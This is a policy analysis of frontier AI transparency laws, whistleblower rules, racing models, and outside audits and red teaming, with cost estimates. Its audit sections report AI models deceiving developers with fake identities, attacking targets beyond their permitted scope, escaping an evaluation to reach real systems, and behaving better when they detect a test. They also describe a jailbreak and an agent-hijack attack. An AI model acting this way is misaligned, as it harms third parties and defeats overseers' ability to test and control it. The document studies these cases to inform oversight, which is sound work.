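There is little official evidence yet of how well developers comply. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is due from January 2027, and the underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If Lifland and colleagues are right about how soon AI will surpass human researchers, developers could release several generations of models between one yearly summary and the next.

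California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Under SB 53, a large developer can now be penalized for breaking its own framework.

Under SB 53, a company still decides what to promise in its framework, and it can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The law could make the company explain a change like that, but couldn't prevent it. It may also encourage vague frameworks, since a precise promise is easier to break.

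The timing of disclosure is another weakness. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted developers to tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, but SB 53 requires a public report only when a model is released. A company could therefore use a model for months to speed up its own research without telling the public. If the company had assessed the risks, state officials might receive a summary of them.

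### Who is free to speak up?

Employees may know what a company has left out of its reports. Under SB 53, a developer can't use a contract to stop safety staff from taking a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The staff must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the transparency rules or that its work, even if legal, poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

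The rules of evidence favour the employee. An employee who sues has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

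But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models but has no such role must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. The new protection also does not cover employees who go to a newspaper. RAISE adds no protections for employees, so those in New York have only the state's general employment law. Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

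### Can openness slow a race?

Information about AI development may be as important to rival companies as to the public. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use game theory in *Racing to Ruin* to examine why this is so and what would make agreement easier.

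In their model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed until each decides to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning profits without further risk of disaster.

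Suppose a firm's profits are *e*^(*αx* − *βy*), where *x* is its own level of technology and *y* is its rival's. Progress increases its profits at rate *α*, and disaster occurs at rate *λ*. If *α* is greater than *λ*, the firm keeps advancing its technology whatever its rival does. If *λ* is greater, it would rather stop, as long as its rival does too.

The firms solve this problem if each can see immediately when the other stops. Once the danger outweighs the gain, a firm left developing alone would choose to stop. Its rival knows this and can safely stop first, so neither goes past that point.

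The table covers the case where the news takes time to arrive. It applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the values in their example (*α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25, *λ* = 1, and a discount rate of 0.1). One unit of time is the average wait for a disaster if the race continues, and the payoffs are multiples of what a firm now earns in one unit of time.

| Average delay before the news arrives | Stop first | Stop second, on hearing that the rival has stopped | Both race forever | Both stop at once |
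|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 10 |

With a delay of 20, a firm that stops first does worse than it would by racing forever. Both firms may then keep racing until a disaster happens, although each would be far better off if they stopped together. The threshold in this example is a delay of 15.

With faster news, stopping first is better than racing forever, and both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium (a set of plans that neither firm could improve on by changing its own). But each firm now does better by stopping second than by stopping first, so it would like to hold out until it hears that the other has stopped. The reward for holding out shrinks from 2.2 to 0.6 as the delay in news falls from 1 to 0.1, and the time the firms waste holding out shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

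The results are less reassuring if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. In the example, the firms can still agree to stop at the same moment if the average delay is more than about 2.3 units. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep going until it has confirmation, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.6. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse by shortening the delay to somewhere in the middle range. With more trust, firms could agree to stop together across a wider range of delays.

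These conclusions depend on the assumption that stopping is permanent. If firms could restart, the threat of restarting might sustain an early agreement or keep a dangerous race going. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that persists after everyone has stopped. If that danger is constant, even a severe one won't end the race, because stopping doesn't remove it.

Clark sees the paper as support for "trust, but verify", as in nuclear arms control. Current transparency laws do little to help rivals verify anything. Neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires a developer to announce that it has started or stopped training a model, and the quarterly summaries go only to officials. Until the new model came out, a competitor might not know that a company had kept training.

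*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) argues that companies may gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, because this makes a slower, safer pace easier to sustain. In its model, firms can develop at full speed or at a safe pace, which is a fraction *g* of full speed. A firm that cheats for a time *L* before its rival finds out gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If the safe pace is half of full speed and the cheating goes unnoticed for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

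Publishing the research itself could slow a race in another way. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete for commercial leadership but share the risk of catastrophe. If all of them published their findings about capabilities at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In an illustrative case, three racing companies get through the critical period in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. One company's restraint wouldn't slow the race at all. The figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and few companies publish anything close to all their findings.

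### Publishing almost everything

The AI Futures Project has proposed "total research transparency" as part of Plan A, under which the United States and China would regulate frontier development together. The public could see nearly everything that a company's researchers see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders could also pay to run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay secret, even from the researchers.

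A researcher at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports the idea after running a study of loss-of-control risk at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI. Its staff could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people can't read, and all four companies said their models didn't. But they couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so they had little chance of finding a danger they hadn't already thought of. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about doors that might be unlocked, without seeing the plans.

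Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When they could talk to more of their peers, they heard many points they had missed. This is first-hand evidence that secrecy made the assessment worse, though it comes from someone whose organisation would benefit from greater access.

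The most obvious objection to publishing everything is that it would destroy trade secrets and help rivals. The METR researcher accepts that companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects, compared with 14 per cent under the most secretive arrangement it considered that still allows new models. It accepts the leaks because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about secret projects. This is reasonable only if the two governments can also restrict secret projects' access to computing power.

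Full publication might also help attackers. To make stealing a model harder, the Project would limit the data leaving research sites to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, smuggling out five terabytes of weights would take 58 days, even using the whole connection. But a technique for defeating a model's safeguards would fit in a single message, and criminals could use it as soon as it was published. This risk is a better argument for SB 53's cybersecurity and public safety exemptions than for its trade secret exemption.

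If companies had no way to hide their results, they might also avoid research that could embarrass them. The AI Futures Project admits that its proposal could encourage this kind of safety theatre.

The objection about trade secrets is much weaker against narrower disclosure. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm needs to know only whether its rival has stopped, and it could learn that without seeing the rival's code. Inspectors who confirmed that a data centre wasn't training a new model would reveal little that a competitor could copy. But such inspections wouldn't help METR judge whether a model was safe, or remove the commercial prize that drives Gan's race.

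Others doubt that anyone will read what companies disclose. California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to judge the quality of frameworks, and only the attorney general can seek a penalty. New York is hiring people for the work. Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee in September 2026, with more to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new $55 million research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

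Total research transparency would produce far more to read, but more people would have a reason to read it. Researchers at a competing company would understand the material and be glad to catch a rival breaking the rules. But they would be less likely to complain about a risky practice that their own company also used.

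## What can audits and red teaming establish?

A company's account of its safety work is useful only if somebody can check it. Outsiders can check it through audits, red teaming or evaluations. Nearly all the specialists surveyed in 2023 wanted audits and red teaming. In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of questions or tasks and score what it does, which can produce a failure rate. A red team changes its approach as it learns and may produce only a single example of a failure. Auditors often draw on both evaluations and red teaming, then judge whether the evidence is good enough.

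### One of each

Britain's AI Security Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026. It ran Astra through a security exercise in a simulation, without the classifiers that normally block hacking, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on the simulated software supply chain (code that other people's programs rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

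Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on targets outside that scope.

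The American testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The centre's experts used early access to learn how the product was built, then attacked the released version in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When they combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. A fixed list of tests would probably have missed this, because neither flaw looked dangerous alone.

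The nearest example of an audit is METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR received non-public material and judged, among other things, whether the report gave enough information and whether its reasoning was rigorous. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. METR could find Anthropic's evidence inadequate without showing that the models were dangerous.

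### Did the findings change a release?

None of these three findings is known to have stopped a release. AISI cannot block a model. It published its Astra results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI published its own account of the model's risks, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The American centre's experts attacked a product already on sale, and OpenAI cites their work as an example of outside testing that led to fixes.

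Testing has led a company to change its safeguards before a launch. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its outside red teamers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final version. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that the safeguards now work.

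In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had since crossed it. Anthropic promised its own analysis. Later that month it delayed its next model, but gave the risk of hacking as the reason.

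### What access adds

Testers who see only a model's answers can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in every thousand tasks, the chance that it behaves well in all of a hundred tests is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The developer may have records of a million earlier tasks, which would contain about a thousand examples. An outside tester who could search those records would be far more likely to find one.

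Outside tests can also come too late, since testers have usually received the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before customers get it. Whether it succeeds also depends on whether the company's monitoring covers every use, what staff do when an alarm goes off, and other things that testers cannot learn from the model's answers.

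METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic shows how much internal evidence can matter. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimates that the pace of progress doubled, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed.

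Auditors in other fields match the strength of their conclusions to the evidence they have seen. An auditor giving "reasonable assurance" states that a claim is accurate, while one giving "limited assurance" says only that they found nothing to suggest it is wrong. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that auditing standards allow only limited assurance when auditors have less than a minimum level of access. An auditor who sees a safety policy but no records of its use can judge what the company intends but not whether the policy works.

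*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI. An audit at the lowest level takes weeks and relies mainly on querying several versions of a model from outside, plus a little non-public information. A more extensive audit takes months and adds partial access to the system's workings, internal documents such as unredacted safety cases, and interviews with staff in several departments.

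Interviews with employees help because auditors do not know what to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees tell outside researchers what the researchers are missing. But employees can be wrong or loyal to their employer, so their accounts are most useful when auditors can check them against records.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. In a study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test unlike those in its training, the model's rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

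Part of that improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests. In its written reasoning, it often mentioned that someone might be evaluating it. It acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more often when they made it less aware. The 0.4 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to what the model would do when it thought nobody was testing it.

Later work suggests the problem persists. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its further research with OpenAI showed that awareness of oversight affects how models behave, and that as training continues, models can increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked. OpenAI revised its Astra system card six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

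Disguising a test is hard. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent in a sealed environment on AISI's own research platform and trying to hide the location from the agent. The agent identified the institute by name, identified one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI called this the main limitation of the Astra results, because a model that recognizes a simulation might attack targets it would leave alone if it thought they were real. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI said only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Testers who can read a model's reasoning may find out what it believed, if it writes this down.

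Capability tests have a related weakness. They show the least a model can do, since it might do better with more time or better tools. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. It published results in December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed.

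The older Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI had stopped each attempt after a day, at least half would have counted as failures. AISI also said the test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching the network, some standard protections were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended.

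### Tests that reach real systems

Some tests in 2026 caused the kind of incident they were supposed to help prevent. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, after a mistake left an outside firm's test environment connected to the internet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month had broken out of one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

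AISI also had an incident when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in late July. It found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quotes from AISI's technical paper. AISI could not tell how far the model recognised that its targets were real.

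AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work more like a human attacker. But according to OpenAI's account, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could and could not do with it. A realistic test of a dangerous ability has to give the model much of what it would use to do harm. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which is safer but less like a real attack. As models become more capable, testing bodies have to spend more on containing them, and it makes less sense to let small or inexperienced groups run the most dangerous tests.

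### Outsiders on the inside

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access to Anthropic like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company, and both companies later signed a White House accord that included outside assessment.

Of the two, Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to that promise. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment team. Anthropic staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal material and details of how the models are designed. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in categories defined in advance.

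OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models work against their developers in secret, and whether OpenAI would notice | They need OpenAI's confirmation, or their own evidence, to publish what employees tell them |
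| METR | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Examines the inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

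None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's main job. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Such disclosure at least lets readers judge how much the assessors could have missed.

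Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

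Employees also have reason to be careful about what they tell assessors. In October OpenAI fired three people who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee who is unsure what the rules allow may decide it is safer to say nothing.

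### Who appoints and pays the auditor?

These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can narrow them or let them lapse. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. An annual audit could establish whether a company did what its safety framework promised over the past year. It would be much less useful for catching a dangerous model before release because it could come too late, like California's yearly incident summaries.

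A duty to hire an auditor also does little if any firm can call itself an auditor. Two California bills tried to address this. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, much like Dean Ball's plan for private regulators. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm their AI had caused.

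The first approach relies mostly on customers to judge their auditors, although complaints might expose the worst ones. The second gives developers a reason to seek certification, but if they can choose among several certifiers, they may pick the most lenient. A bad certificate could then protect the company that bought it.

Payment creates the same temptation. METR takes no money from companies for its assessments, though they have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should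 have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Donations can pay for a few pilots but probably not for yearly audits of every frontier developer. One solution would be to charge developers a fee and let a public body choose the auditors. An auditor that found something embarrassing would then not risk losing its next contract.

### Can an audit give false assurance?

Some security specialists worry that an audit will make people trust a company more than the evidence justifies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he compares them with the resident teams that examine large banks. He argues that the six will find real problems in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest unexamined.

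The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports him. The three outside researchers had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

One reply is that people can learn a lot from a bad result, even if they learn little from a clean one. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 60 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe ones. The first row of the table shows how each result should change the 20 per cent estimate. In the second row, dangerous models detect half the tests that would have caught them and behave well during those tests. In the third, a larger share of safe models misbehave because the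 scenario looks like a game.

| | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 60% | 2% | 9% | 88% |
| Dangerous models recognise half the tests | 30% | 2% | 15% | 79% |
| Safe models treat the test as a game | 60% | 20% | 11% | 43% |

If dangerous models recognise the test, a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety, but a bad result is still strong evidence of danger. This is a reason to use tests to find problems, and a reason not to treat a clean result as a certificate of safety. In the third row, however, the model is more likely to be safe than dangerous even after a bad result. A company could argue this about any embarrassing result from a simulation, and outsiders could answer it only if they had the model's reasoning and records of its behaviour in real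 use.

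## Are these policies as cheap as their supporters say?

Even a small benefit justifies a policy that imposes almost no burden, so much of the case for these measures depends on how burdensome they are. Winter and Bullock expect their proposals to place "only negligible burdens on AI companies" and to cost mainly taxpayers' money. They are probably right that the sums are small. It is harder to know how much the measures would delay useful products, lead to leaks of sensitive information and take up the time of scarce experts.

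### What governments and developers pay

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated what SB 53 would cost the state while the bill was still in the legislature. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and about $2 million a year after that, on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, would cost $2.5 million, and the committee could not say how much it would cost to run. Lawmakers later made a different agency responsible for the incident reports and dropped a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030, so the actual cost may differ. The committee gave no figure for developers' costs.

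Taxpayers in New York and Illinois may pay very little for their states' AI laws, because both states pass administrative costs on to developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* divides the running costs of the state's new AI office among the large developers, without setting a cap. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that Illinois will also charge developers for administering its law, SB 315.

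The Future Society, which advocates stricter rules, produced one of the more detailed estimates of developers' costs. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a draft of the EU's AI Act that was tougher on general-purpose models than the other versions then under discussion. The analysis assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three to five months, and that the developer would fail its first outside evaluation and pay for a second.

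| Computing operations used in training | Investment in the model | Extra internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Compliance as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61m | €0.36m | €0.10m | €0.36m | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234m | €0.48m | €0.14m | €0.36m | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993m | €0.64m | €0.41m | €0.36m | 0.07% |

Compliance costs about €1.4 million for one of the largest models. A developer that released three such models a year would spend a little under $5 million, which is 1 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 0.02 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion.

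The figure for outside evaluation is probably too low for a thorough assessment, because it assumes a mature market in routine audits. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two years of one person's work. At €425,000 a year, the highest salary The Future Society used, that work would cost about €850,000, twice the estimate for the largest models.

The auditor's fee is only part of the expense. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also lists the time of managers who negotiate the review, employees who give interviews and lawyers who check what the reviewers may see. Some of these costs are fixed, so even a narrow review may be too expensive for a small company.

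### Would small firms have to pay?

Fixed costs burden the smallest developers most, and the 1.34 per cent in the table understates this because it is based on OpenAI's payroll, with staff costs of €41 million a year even for a developer of a 10²⁴ model. With a staff bill of €5 million, the share would be 3.4 per cent. The same compliance work would cost about a sixth of the $6 million that DeepSeek apparently spent on its final training run.

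The American laws exempt developers of models this small because their computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A company that only uses another developer's model or builds a product on it is not a frontier developer under New York's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A developer that exceeds the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold must report critical incidents and publish basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses.

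The California Legislature (2025) recorded both sides of the argument over SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said that planning for speculative misuse would put "a heavy administrative burden" on startups. The bill's sponsors replied that it would impose "no burden on smaller companies". The sponsors exaggerated slightly, since a small company could still train a very large model, but they are much closer to the truth than the Chamber. Part of the Chamber's letter attacked a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the final law does not use.

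The complaint is stronger against Europe's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which can apply to small firms. According to The Future Society, the European Commission estimated in its 2021 impact assessment that a quality management system would cost roughly €330,000 and technical documentation €20,000 to €30,000. A firm with revenue of €2 million would have to spend more than a sixth of it on the two together. By contrast, the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models applies only to a "small number of providers", according to the Commission.

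Even a demanding duty can be affordable if it applies only to the largest developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that these companies can absorb the cost of writing a full safety argument, and that a regulator can review the arguments faster and more thoroughly when there are few of them.

### Delay could cost more than compliance

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue expects a new model to add $2 billion a year. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced for its next model, would cost it about $230 million in sales, unless customers bought later. That is more than a hundred times the compliance estimate for a large model. Customers would also wait longer for a useful product, though advocates of a pause would count the delay as a benefit.

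California's fiscal analysis does not estimate the cost of delay. There was little reason to include it, since none of the state laws makes a developer wait for an official's approval. Requiring audits before release would create that cost. The Center for AI Policy proposed such a requirement in 2025, and most Americans say they support one.

The cost would then depend largely on when the testing took place. The internal tests in The Future Society's estimate last a little over five months for the largest models. Running them alongside training might delay a release by days, but if they could start only when the model was finished, the company in this example would lose nearly $900 million in sales.

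A developer also has to decide what happens if a review finds that the developer has broken its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues describe a minimalist review that delays nothing and more ambitious ones that delay certain actions until the developer complies in key areas. The minimalist review is cheaper, but it gives the developer less reason to fix the problems reviewers find.

### Leaks and scarce experts

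An outside reviewer may see security systems, unreleased plans and details of how a company trains its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive banking data at Capital One. The total does not measure the risk of a single review, because it leaves out how many outsiders had access without causing an incident.

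Companies can reduce the risk of a leak by logging which files reviewers open, or by making them read documents in a secure room. A review may also find weaknesses before a thief does. But deeper access tends to make an audit more informative and a leak more harmful. Published reports carry less risk because the developer can redact them. The Chamber of Progress feared that having to explain a redaction could itself reveal sensitive information, but New York's law requires an explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

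Transparency laws also need few AI researchers. The eight people California's Department of Justice wanted were attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. Audits would need more of them. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in May 2025. If each had a yearly assessment as large as Apollo's, the work would take 24 people a full year. That is nearly a quarter of the technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, if it has about a hundred.

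An accounting firm could do the simplest reviews. Illinois, however, requires auditors to have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither auditor nor developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was satisfied that specialist firms and the large accounting companies could do the work. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

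### Is a 95 per cent chance of waste acceptable?

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hardly worry about the cost of preparation. They write that even if there is a 95 per cent chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some positive impact would justify the cost "a thousand times over".

Suppose a good outcome from transformative AI is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one, which is roughly a year of world output. An expected benefit of $2 billion would be a thousand times the $2 million California spends in a year. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of working would provide that benefit if, when it worked, it raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.04 percentage points (0.05 × 0.0004 × $100 trillion = $2 billion). It would break even with a thousandth of that increase. So the argument is strong where the only cost is a modest amount of public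 money, but "some positive impact" could be too small to justify a much more expensive programme.

The argument also assumes that the measure has no real chance of doing comparable harm. If it has a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome and a 4 per cent chance of making it worse by the same amount, four fifths of the expected benefit disappears. If the chance of harm is 6 per cent, the measure is a bad idea even if it is free. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, but people rarely know these small probabilities well enough to say which is larger. For example, a law that made companies publish their safety tests might have a 5 per cent chance of preventing a disaster, but a law that kept the tests secret from attackers might have the same chance.

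The argument also fails if the same people could do something better. Suppose a team of experts has a 5 per cent chance of preventing a disaster by auditing a company and a 10 per cent chance of preventing an equally bad one through research. Paying them to audit instead of doing research would make the world less safe. More money can pay for training more experts, but that takes years.

Whistleblower protection meets these conditions best. It takes up almost none of the experts' time, and the main downside Winter and Bullock identify is a few frivolous lawsuits. Incident reports and published frameworks also do well, as long as companies can redact what would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock describe an abandoned federal reporting rule as requiring roughly five companies to send one email every few months. That leaves out the work needed to prepare the email, but developers already do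 much of this work voluntarily.

Shared computers mostly cost money, though researchers could also use them to make AI more capable. Alignment research needs researchers, who are scarce, but it may be the best use of their time. People who want a pause may still object if the research helps companies sell more AI.

Thorough audits and red teaming fit the argument worst, because they need the scarcest experts and can expose secrets or, as happened in 2026, let a model loose on real systems. They may still be worth doing, but their supporters have to show that a benefit is likely and can't rely on a small chance of a huge one. Winter and Bullock concede that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as disclosure, though they think well-designed rules would keep the burden fairly small.

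### Do light duties stay light?

Market-first critics fear that governments will keep adding to a cheap rule, and some evidence supports them. New York's regulator can consider further reporting requirements, and MultiState notes that the state's charge on developers had no equivalent in California's law. Illinois then adopted a similar charge and also required yearly audits, which lawmakers in California and New York had considered and dropped.

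Lawmakers have also made these rules lighter. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million, but the final law caps them at $1 million. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, which may make it easier to comply in several states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

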